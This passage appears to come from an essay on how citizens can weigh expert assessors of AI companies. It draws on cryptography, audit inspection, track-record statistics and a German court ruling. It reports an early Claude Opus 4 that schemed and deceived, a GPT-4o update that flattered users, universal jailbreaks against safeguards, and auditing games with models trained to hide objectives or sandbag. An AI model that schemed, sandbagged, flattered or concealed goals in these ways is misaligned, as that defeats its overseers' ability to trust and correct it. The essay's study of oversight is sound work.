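| Condition | Can a novice judge it? |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the testers' conclusion would probably have severe consequences | Yes, because she knows what a biological weapon could do |
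| The company's study violates the field's established standards | Rarely, unless experts explain the violation |
| The study protects the company from a false alarm by exposing the public to more risk | Sometimes, if she can learn how the company designed it |
| The company and the public bear different risks | Usually, because the company would lose sales and the public could lose lives |

The second and third conditions often go together. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt discusses industry-funded research on bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Some researchers tested it on a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made any harm harder to detect. Company X could do something similar by testing its model only with clumsy questions. A novice could understand the problem once someone pointed it out, but would be unlikely to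 find it herself.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that such criteria don't reliably identify harmful dissent. Experts can reasonably disagree about which standards apply and how to balance the risks, and attempts to suppress bad dissent may silence useful critics. The conditions a novice can judge most easily also concern only what is at stake. Company X would lose sales from a false alarm even if its objection were correct, so its interest is a reason to ask an unpaid expert about the study, not to assume the study is wrong.

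### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

Encryption depends on random numbers, because someone who can predict them may be able to work out the secret keys. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard containing four methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones.

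The generator uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output, they could predict what it would produce next. Nobody else could calculate the number in a reasonable time, and the constants would look the same whether or not anyone had it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possible back door in a short conference talk in August 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting one. That November, Schneier advised readers of *Wired* never to use the generator, but NIST kept it in the standard.

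In September 2013, The New York Times reported that documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. In 2014, outside experts who reviewed NIST's procedures advised it to build its own expertise and depend less on the NSA. NIST removed the generator from the final version of the standard in 2015.

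A layperson in 2008 could have learned several relevant facts without following the mathematics:

- Two qualified people had described a specific weakness, and their employer had no obvious reason to invent one.
- Nobody had publicly shown how the NSA chose the constants.
- The NSA had an interest in reading encrypted messages.
- The standard included three other generators, all much faster.

Lackey notes that experts who disagree about a field's main questions often agree about which considerations matter. Here, no one seriously disputed the critics' mathematics, which implied that security depended on where the constants came from. The open question was whether anyone had kept the secret number, and a layperson could see that NIST's approval didn't settle it.

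She also had a reason not to assume the worst. In the 1970s, critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables used by an earlier encryption standard, DES. In the early 1990s, researchers learned that the tables protected against a powerful attack that outsiders had only recently discovered. But the agency had also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken DES, so its record gave her some reason for both trust and suspicion.

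Most people in 2008 had never heard of the warning, and it was reasonable for them to defer to NIST even though NIST was wrong. Someone who had read Schneier's article could still reasonably think there was probably no back door, but she could no longer treat the official standard as settling the matter. Anyone choosing a generator had little reason to take the risk, because the same standard offered three alternatives.

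Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked about Q in 2004. A contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected another way of choosing it and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. If NIST had published that exchange with the standard in 2006, outsiders could have learned about a year before the conference talk that a NIST cryptographer had asked about Q and hadn't received a full answer.

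### When assessors and AI companies disagree

AI companies have sometimes published outside assessments less favourable than their own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report that included findings from Apollo, which had tested an early version. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic concluded that the concerning behaviour it had seen in Claude Opus 4 didn't amount to a major new risk.

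These conclusions don't flatly contradict each other, because Anthropic changed the model after Apollo's tests. Anthropic said the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions and that further training had largely fixed this. Apollo also thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice. But Apollo's published findings covered only the early version, so readers could see that they had mainly Anthropic's word that the fix had worked. If the two organisations had jointly announced that they found no major new risk in the model, readers wouldn't have known to ask whether the fix had worked.

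Assessors can also agree with a company's conclusion but not its reasons. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but disputed parts of the argument. Such a review, like a Supreme Court judge's separate opinion, shows readers which arguments the shared conclusion doesn't depend on.

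The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. To see how much disagreement a joint statement can hide, suppose Company X's five assessors are independent, face no pressure, and have the original error rates. They jointly announce that they "found no breach" whenever at least three reach that conclusion. A citizen again starts out 50% confident that there was no breach.

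| What the citizen learns | Her confidence that there was no breach |
|---|---|
| Only the joint statement | 86% |
| All five found no breach | 99.6% |
| Four found no breach and one disagreed | 92% |
| Three found no breach and two disagreed | 36% |

Each clean report triples the odds that there was no breach, but each report of a breach divides those odds by seven. The difference arises because these assessors miss breaches more often than they raise false alarms. Two reports of a breach therefore outweigh three clean reports. Someone who sided with the majority, a practice that Coady defends with qualifications, would choose the wrong group.

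The citizen would learn still more if the assessors explained why they disagreed. The two who reported a breach might have misread an ambiguous rule, in which case she could read the rule herself. Or they might have been the only ones to visit the data centre.

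## Track records and tests of the checkers

If three of Company X's assessors report no breach and two report a breach, a citizen might ask which of them have been right before. Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. But it is hard to see how a novice could use this evidence, because counting an expert's successes requires knowing which of their answers were correct, and a novice can't judge answers in the field.

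### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only from a particular standpoint, and standpoints change with time. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that he has a source of knowledge she lacks.

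The best successes are also hard to reach by guessing. A doctor who finds the right medicine has picked it from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that would have failed.

An auditor's verdict on Company X has neither advantage. He has only two answers to choose from, and "no breach" will usually be right even if he has no skill. The truth may also never become public, because a company that hid a training run well enough to fool the auditor may have hidden it from everyone else for good. An auditor with a spotless record may therefore be skilled, may have been lucky enough never to face a breach, or may have missed breaches that nobody else has noticed.

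### How little a clean record proves

Suppose 2% of training runs break the limit. An auditor who always reports "clean" without opening a file is right 98% of the time. A second auditor, who investigates properly, catches 80% of breaches and raises a false alarm on 3% of compliant runs.

| | Always reports "clean" | Investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 98% | 96.7% |
| Breaches caught | None | 80% |
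| Chance of a breach after a clean report | 2% | 0.4% |

Anyone who chose between the two auditors by accuracy would wrongly hire the lazy one. He would also have about a two-in-three chance of completing 20 audits without a mistake. If only a quarter of the breaches he missed were ever discovered, his chance of having a record that looked perfect would rise to nine in ten.

To find out how good an auditor is at catching breaches, a citizen has to set aside all the cases in which there was nothing to catch. Suppose he has faced n breaches and caught every one. If he really misses a proportion p of them, his chance of such a run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians often treat p as too high to be plausible once that chance drops below 5%, which gives an upper bound:

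> (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 catches in a row, the bound is about 10%. An auditor who missed one breach in ten would still have a 4% chance of a run that long. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 catches in a row.

The formula assumes that someone verified each success and that the cases were independent, so thirty clean audits do not by themselves count as thirty successes. Catching thirty careless mistakes is also weak evidence of how well an auditor would do against a company that was trying to deceive him.

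### When everyone follows the best record

Even complete and accurate records can mislead a community. In *Track Records*, Huang shows this with a computer simulation in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. The coin's probability of landing heads is one of six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and every scientist tosses it once per round. The scientists differ in how accurately they reason from the tosses and in how much weight they give to others' opinions.

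Before each toss, every scientist uses her current beliefs to estimate the chance of heads, and the simulation scores that prediction as 1 minus the square of the error. Someone who gave heads a 30% chance scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails. A scientist's track record is her average score so far, and everyone can see everyone else's. Each scientist consults the people with the best records, ranging from the top 5% for the choosiest scientists to the top half for the most open-minded.

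Huang compared this community with one whose members rated each other but never changed their beliefs in response. She ran each simulation 600 times, with 100 rounds per run. The scientists who learned from the best performers ended up less accurate on average than those who ignored everyone. The community also became much worse at recognising its experts, in that the scientists whose advice others sought most were less reliably those with the most accurate beliefs.

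In her explanation, some scientists have good records by chance after a handful of tosses, and others start to adopt their opinions. Soon everyone believes nearly the same thing, and track records can no longer distinguish the better scientists from the rest. If the true chance of heads is 70%, someone who believes 70% will average a score of 0.7900, while someone who believes 72% will average 0.7896. Noticing that difference would take an enormous number of tosses.

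Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone, and a little when half of them chose their advisers at random. But many fields can't wait, and a scientist who wants to be right has little reason to consult people with poor records. Huang notes that a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman gave much better results, partly because its members slowly learned whom to trust.

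These are simple models, and Huang doesn't claim that they show what has happened in any real science. Still, AI evaluation resembles her unlucky community in having short records. If an assessor became famous for one early catch and the others all adopted its methods, a citizen who followed the most respected assessors might be relying on one group's luck. The assessors would also find it harder to correct the mistake than Huang's scientists do, because they don't see a result after every round.

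### Cryptography under public attack

Cryptographers publish their methods in full and invite strangers to break them, sometimes for a cash prize. Someone who breaks a method can often convince even people who couldn't follow the attack that it worked. A method that survives has passed a kind of test, although nobody knows exactly how many people tried to break it or how hard they tried.

SIKE had a respectable record of this kind. It grew out of a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, and its designers entered it in NIST's competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Specialists studied it for years, and in early July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for a fourth round. At the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that could recover a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. Their program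 also solved puzzles for which Microsoft had offered prizes of up to $50,000. SIKE's designers soon accepted that it was insecure.

The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in an area few cryptographers knew. Because the specialists shared this gap in their knowledge, people who tried in different years often tried related ideas, and eleven years of survival didn't amount to eleven independent successes.

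SIKE's failure discredited the scheme more than it discredited the people vouching for it. NIST had not made it a standard and was still asking for more study. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. In June 2022, a cryptographer could have correctly told the public that nobody had found a practical attack, but not that SIKE was secure. A novice can learn from how experts phrased their assurances before a failure, as well as from the failure itself.

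A long track record is also evidence only about the things people actually tried to break. The mathematics behind a proof system may have withstood decades of attacks, but the program that Company X wrote last month has no such record.

### Financial audit and its inspectors

Outsiders can't attack a company's accounts in this way, because they can't see the records behind them. In the United States, a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors instead. In 2025, it examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 23% of these audits, down from 38% in 2024. The rate in 2023 was 46%, according to the PCAOB.

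The rates vary greatly between firms. The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit about 80% of the US stock market by value and had a combined rate of 8%. Flook, in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, puts the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, at 34% and 33%. Jha gives a rate of 58% for firms outside the United States that don't belong to a global network.

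A deficiency of this kind means that, in the inspectors' view, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection: Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that the company's accounts may still be correct, so these figures don't measure the share of audits that reached the wrong answer. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are correct, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed, three had such a deficiency, and the inspectors classed none of the three as having an incorrect opinion. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts one corrected set of accounts among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. The Center represents the audit profession, so it has reason to emphasise that number.

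The deficiency rate is still useful to a novice. An auditor who signs without enough evidence may be right, as may one who always reports "clean". The inspectors judge whether the work could have supported the verdict, which they can do even if nobody ever learns whether it was true.

The rate doesn't describe a typical audit, however, because inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and read only parts of each. At Deloitte they picked 12 of the 64 at random, and none of those 12 had a serious deficiency. But 12 is a small sample. Even if the inspectors missed nothing, the rate across all of Deloitte's audits could be as high as 22%, by the exact version of the calculation above.

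Somebody also needs to judge the inspectors' track record. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% and then 8%. These changes may reflect differences in the quality of the audits or in how strict the inspectors were. The PCAOB warns that results from different years aren't necessarily comparable.

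CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that lenient inspection deserves serious consideration as an explanation for the results. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. By the post's calculation, chance alone would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's latest one about once in 14,000 times. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the public never learns which ones the board removed. The post admits that leniency is a speculative explanation.

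Other figures are evidence against the idea that inspectors favoured only the most powerful firms. Jha reports that the rate for US firms outside the global networks but large enough for annual inspection fell even further, from 52% to 18%. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that the same regulator still found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it selected, so its inspectors were still looking for them. Inspectors may still have become more lenient in general. The PCAOB's chairman said in October 2026 that it was trying to identify what had caused the improvement.

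Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. This would give citizens published figures, which they almost entirely lack today. They would also face the same question of whether a falling deficiency rate reflects better assessors or a weaker inspector.

### Verdicts on AI that later events tested

There is little public record of AI evaluation, but later events have tested some verdicts. The quickest reversal came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Within days of the release, users noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company later explained that its release tests hadn't measured flattery.

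Anthropic's safeguards against questions about weapons are a less clear-cut case. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public, and within about a week one participant found a universal jailbreak. The first result may have been accurate for the version tested, but it didn't hold for the revised version or for a larger group of attackers.

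The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. An assessor can prove that safeguards can fail by showing the developer a failure.

Reassuring verdicts about catastrophe are much harder to confirm. In August 2025, METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of several ways, such as by sabotaging its developers' work. No such catastrophe has followed, but that adds very little to METR's track record. If METR had been wrong and the model had posed a 10% risk of catastrophe, there would still have been a 90% chance of avoiding one. The likelihood ratio in favour of METR's judgement is therefore only about 1.1.

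It can be equally hard to credit an assessor for a warning that a company acts on. Apollo warned about an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic agreed that it had a problem and changed it. This counts in favour of Apollo's warning, but nobody will find out what that version would have done in wide use. An assessor who persuades companies to fix problems will have fewer warnings confirmed by visible harm than one whom companies ignore.

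The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed that OpenAI was wrong in a different kind of judgement, that its test environment would contain the agents inside it. As with GPT-4o, outsiders could see the failure once it happened. A few such cases can't provide an error rate for any assessor, since they are known only because they became public.

### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

A tester who plants a fault already knows the right answer, so he can check the auditor's verdict immediately. The back-checks in Gujarat worked similarly, except that staff repeated real measurements instead of planting faults.

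Laboratories have long undergone such tests. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hugh Hansen and colleagues, 1985) examined 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. The researchers prepared samples containing known drugs and had the clinics submit them as if they came from patients. Error rates on the samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100% across the laboratories. The researchers also concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests, which is the main argument for keeping a test secret.

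Most crime laboratories still use tests that their analysts can recognise as tests. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began mixing invented cases into its analysts' ordinary work. Callan Hundt and colleagues (2020) reported that the laboratory had completed 901 of these test samples by the end of 2018, and that analysts had recognised only 51 of them as tests.

Brett Gardner and colleagues (2021) examined about two and a half years of the laboratory's blind fingerprint cases, which included 376 prints in 144 cases. The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, though they did make other kinds of error. If every print had given them an independent chance to make a false match, the 3 ÷ n rule would put the upper bound on their false-match rate at about 0.8%. Many prints probably gave them no such chance, so the real bound is higher. Even so, a juror in Houston can learn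 more about fingerprint examiners from these blind cases than from many years of convictions that nobody overturned.

AI assessors are harder to test in secret than crime laboratories. A laboratory handles so many cases that a fake one goes unnoticed, but an assessor may examine only a few models a year and know each developer personally. Someone inside the AI company would also have to plant the fault that the assessor is meant to find, and the company has an interest in the result.

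### Searching a model for a planted objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind exercise of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated system that scores a model's answers during training, an objective its users wouldn't want. For example, the model had learned that this system supposedly favoured chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

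Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. They knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise but not what the objective was. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

This is encouraging evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective if they have enough access, but it doesn't provide a detection rate that a citizen could apply to Company X. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, by the same 5% standard as before. All the teams examined the same model with one planted fault, so the exercise couldn't show how well they would detect other faults, or how often they would report a fault in a model that had none. The fourth team's failure fits the view that access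 matters, but a single team might have failed for other reasons.

Later exercises used different auditors and different faults. In July 2025, Anthropic described AI agents that carry out audits and tested one of them on the same model. Another agent searched for ten behaviours that researchers had planted. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and another team tried to identify the underperformers.

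| Auditor | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams with access to the model's internals and training data | Find one hidden objective | 3 of 3 succeeded |
| One human team that could only exchange messages with the model | Find the same objective | Failed |
| An AI agent working alone | Find the same objective | 13% of attempts succeeded |
| Many AI agents whose findings another agent combined | Find the same objective | 42% of attempts succeeded |
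| An AI agent searching widely | Find ten planted behaviours | Found 7 |
| A human team | Separate underperforming models from normal ones | Could not do so reliably |

The last result is the least comfortable. The exercise was also a more realistic test in one way, because some of the models had no fault to find. An auditor who knows that a fault exists can keep searching until he finds it. In ordinary work he has to decide when to stop, and he may miss a fault or report one that doesn't exist.

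Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Researchers who build a deceptive model on purpose might leave traces that accidental deception wouldn't, or make the deception harder to detect. Testing auditors on many kinds of fault reduces this worry. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which researchers can use to compare auditing methods.

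A regulator could turn such exercises into a public record. Suppose it planted 30 breaches of various kinds in sets of training records, mixed them with clean sets, and gave them all to Company X's auditors. If the auditors caught 24, their detection rate would be about 80%, with a plausible range from 61% to 92%. If a citizen thought there was a 10% chance that the company had broken the limit, a clean report from these auditors would lower her estimate to between 1% and 4%. That range is wide, but it is based on evidence, whereas without the test she would have to rely on the auditors' own estimate of how good they are.

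She would still need to know who chose the faults, because a company that tested its own auditors could plant 30 obvious ones. The regulator could publish a cryptographic commitment to the list before the audit and reveal the list afterwards, so that no one could quietly drop the faults the auditors missed. Outside experts could then judge how hard the faults were to find without access to Company X's secrets.

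## From believing a report to accepting the arrangement

Suppose a citizen thinks, based on a regulator's tests, that there is a 3% chance that Company X broke the limit. She still has to decide what to do. She might use the company's products, vote for a party that wants stricter rules, or join a campaign to close the data centre. Someone else who also puts the chance at 3% could reasonably choose differently, because being wrong might harm them more.

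### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. Alston quotes his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. A person believes a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up, and accepts it if they have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true.

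Alston gives the example of a defensive captain in American football. The captain thinks the other team will probably send its fullback into the middle of the line, but he doesn't feel sure, because nobody can predict exactly what a quarterback will call. He has to place his players before the play starts, so he accepts that the fullback will run up the middle and lines them up to stop him.

Alston argues that people can't choose their beliefs this way. He couldn't, for example, come to believe that Sam is trustworthy just by deciding to. Acceptance is voluntary, but only within limits. The captain, for example, couldn't have accepted that the quarterback would turn round and run the wrong way.

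Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who heard damaging gossip about the defendant before the trial may be unable to stop believing it, but she can leave it out of her reasoning when she votes.

Company X therefore can't expect people to believe its assessors just because it asks them to. It can offer people evidence, or it can ask them to act as if the assessors were right. Anyone asked to act that way can reasonably ask what would happen if the assessors were wrong.

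Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another. When a citizen uses Company X's chatbot to plan a holiday, she might accept that the company kept to the limit, but she might not accept this when she votes on whether its software should run the power grid.

### Believing experts without following their advice

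Experts often tell people what to do as well as what is true. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing a claim because an expert made it, from recommendation trust, which is believing that one should do something because an expert said so.

Bennett describes a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer whose doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. She has recently divorced and gone back to work, and the chemotherapy would make her ill for months. She may believe everything the doctor tells her about the cancer and still doubt the advice, because she thinks the doctor has underestimated how much her job matters to her. To follow the advice on trust, she needs reason to think the doctor has good grounds for believing the treatment fits her values. The doctor has to understand those values and take them into account, but doesn't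 have to share them.

Apollo made both a factual report and a recommendation when it assessed an early version of Claude Opus 4. It reported that the model schemed and advised against deploying it. A reader could believe the finding and still reject the advice.

Bennett imagines three people who believe what scientists say about Covid-19 but don't follow their advice. One thinks the scientists care too little about personal liberty. Another shares their aim of protecting the health service but thinks their strategy will damage the economy that pays for it. The third belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects the scientists overlooked people like her. Citizens could have similar doubts about Company X's assessors. If the assessors recommend releasing the new model, a citizen might believe the training run stayed below the limit and still object that the limit is too high, or that her town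 will bear the risks while others get the benefits.

Bennett finds that two of Anderson's criteria for judging scientists still work for recommendations, because dishonesty and evasive answers are reasons to doubt advice as well as factual claims. The other two, credentials and agreement among experts, work less well. A doctorate in computer security doesn't show that an assessor knows what the public cares about. Agreement among experts may make people more suspicious if they think the experts agree because they come from the same social class.

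Values also affect factual reports. Bennett accepts that people who model an epidemic have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate its spread. An auditor makes a similar choice when she decides how strange a training log must look before she reports a breach. If she gives only her verdict, readers can't tell how much doubt she was willing to tolerate.

### A threshold for acceptance

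How confident a citizen needs to be before she accepts a claim depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Let C be the loss from accepting it if it is false, and R the loss from refusing it if it is true, each compared with making the right decision. C might include the damage done by a model that Company X should never have built. R might include going without a useful product, or the expense of a second inspection that finds nothing.

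If she accepts the claim, there is a 1 − *p* chance that she is wrong, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)C. If she refuses it, her expected cost is *p*R. Accepting is better when:

> (1 − *p*)C < *p*R, which means *p* > C ÷ (C + R)

| Cost of wrongly accepting | Confidence she needs | Highest chance of a breach she can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as wrongly refusing | 50% | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 83.3% | 16.7% |
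| 20 times as high | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 100 times as high | 99.0% | 1.0% |

A voter's threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms. A single voter has very little influence on what happens to Company X, but this reduces both harms by the same proportion, so her threshold stays the same.

She can therefore believe a claim and still refuse to accept it. If wrongly accepting it would be 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, she should refuse even when she is 93% confident that there was no breach. Most people would say she believes the claim at that level of confidence, and she might say so herself.

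She can also accept an arrangement without being confident that it will work. Suppose Company X offers to let in assessors, and she is 40% confident that they are any good. If she wrongly supports the offer, the public gets some worthless reports, and if she wrongly opposes it, nobody inspects the company. If she thinks the second mistake is twice as bad, she should support the offer as long as her confidence in the assessors is above 33%, which it is.

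When she estimates how bad each mistake would be, she has to consider what the arrangement might replace. A weak inspection could give politicians an excuse to drop a law that would have required a strong one. If that made wrongly supporting the offer three times as bad as wrongly opposing it, her threshold would rise to 75%, and 40% confidence would be far too low.

### One clean report, with invented numbers

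The following illustration combines the threshold with what a citizen might learn about Company X's assessors. All the numbers are invented:

- Before any inspection, the chance that the company broke the limit is 10%.
- If it kept to the limit, the assessors give it a clean report 95% of the time.
- If it broke the limit, they detect this 60% of the time.
- Wrongly accepting the clean report costs 20 times as much as wrongly refusing it, so she can tolerate a 4.8% chance of a breach.

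If 1,000 companies were in this position and 100 of them had broken the limit, the assessors would miss 40 of those 100 and give clean reports to 855 of the 900 that hadn't. Of the 895 clean reports, 40, or 4.5%, would be wrong, so she should accept the report.

If the company restricts the assessors' access and this halves their detection rate to 30%, they miss 70 of the 100 breaches, so 70 of 925 clean reports, or 7.6%, are wrong. She should then refuse the report, even though its wording may be identical.

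The table shows how other changes would affect her decision.

| What changes | Chance of a breach after clean reports | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | Accept |
| Restricted access halves detection | 7.6% | Refuse |
| The chance of a breach was 11% to begin with | 4.9% | Refuse |
| Wrongly accepting costs 25 times as much, so she can tolerate only 3.8% | 4.5% | Refuse |
| Three assessors with restricted access work independently, and all give clean reports | 4.3% | Accept |

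The last row assumes the assessors face different restrictions. If Company X barred all three from the same room, the second and third assessors would add much less.

The decision to accept is fragile. It reverses if the chance that a company broke a rule is 11% rather than 10%, a difference nobody could detect. The detection rate is also hard to know. Even if a regulator had tested the assessors with 30 planted breaches and they had caught 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. The chance of a breach after a clean report would then be between 2.6% and 6.5%, and her threshold lies within that range.

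She can still decide without knowing the detection rate. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 45% or 75%, she should use the average of 60% and accept the report. But if she knew the rate, she would refuse at 45% and accept at 75%, so she has a good reason to ask for a test of the assessors first if the decision can wait.

The cost ratio is even less certain than the detection rate, because it depends partly on what people value. Someone who fears a catastrophe might set it at 1,000, and a patient waiting for a drug that Company X's model could help discover might set it at 2. They could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the decision, so it would be a mistake to tell the more cautious person that she doesn't understand the science.

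### The German voting-machine judgment

So far, a citizen's decision has depended only on probabilities and consequences. Some people object that in public matters, good evidence that a system is reliable isn't enough, because citizens are entitled to check it themselves.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered this objection in a case about electronic voting, *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). In the 2005 federal election, about two million voters in five states had used machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically and printed only the totals. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, saying this would reveal Nedap's company secrets.

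The Court saw no indication that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with one. It still ruled that using them was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It derived this rule from three principles:

- **Democracy:** An election transfers power from the people to parliament, and every other official's authority depends on that transfer. Voters must be able to satisfy themselves that it was lawful.
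- **The republic:** Elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is a job for citizens too.
- **The rule of law:** People can control how the state uses its power only if they can see what it does, and this includes the officials who run elections.

The judges didn't think expert testing could replace checks by ordinary voters. They thought publishing the test reports or the machines' source code would help little, because only specialists could evaluate them and the tests took place long before the vote. They also considered seals, guarded storage and criminal penalties insufficient by themselves.

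The Court didn't ban all voting machines. For example, a machine could print a paper record for each voter to check before casting the vote and for officials to keep for a recount. The judges also allowed exceptions to public scrutiny for good constitutional reasons. Postal voting is harder to monitor, for example, but it lets more people vote. They found no comparable reason to use Nedap's machines. Speed didn't justify them, since Germany usually had preliminary results within hours using paper ballots.

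The judges let the 2005 result stand, although they rejected the arrangement that had produced it. They thought that any effect on the make-up of parliament was marginal at most and didn't justify undoing part of an election.

### Whether its reasons reach beyond elections

The Court's argument from democracy applies least well to AI because it relies on the special role of elections, which give parliament the authority to supervise everything else. If citizens can check the election, they have some assurance that the people who write the rules for Company X are their real representatives. They don't need to repeat every inspection those representatives order.

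The argument from the republic could apply to anything that concerns all citizens. That may well include advanced AI, but it also includes drinking water, aircraft and medicines, and few people think a water company should have to use only tests that every customer can perform. Someone who wanted to extend the Court's rule to AI but not to water would have to explain the difference.

The argument from the rule of law is about the state, while Company X is a private business. But the argument becomes relevant if a regulator relies on confidential assessments to decide whether the company may release a model. Citizens would then have a strong claim to see what the regulator decided, what rule it applied and which assessors it relied on, all of which they can understand without expertise.

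The Bundesverfassungsgericht also gave a practical reason that fits AI well. Rigging a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, but one change to a program could affect every machine that runs it. A flaw in an AI model could affect millions of users at once. This is a good reason for special precautions, but it doesn't show that laypeople must be able to carry them out.

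Voters also had a simple alternative, since almost any adult can watch other people count paper ballots. Nobody has found an equally simple way to inspect a training run, so the Court's rule would forbid Company X's training run however well experts had inspected it. Some people would welcome that result, but they would need to argue that society shouldn't build what the public can't check. The judges didn't need that argument, because voters could give up Nedap's machines and lose very little.

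A cryptographic proof that officials had counted the votes correctly would probably fail the Court's test if voters needed a specialist to explain it. However, the judges left open whether some other technology could let voters verify the count themselves.

### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims and experts help work out how to achieve them. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, report his view that expertise acts as a filter that makes policies more sensitive to the truth. In the case of Company X, citizens would choose the limit and decide how much worse it would be to miss a breach than to raise a false alarm, and the assessors would estimate the chance of a breach.

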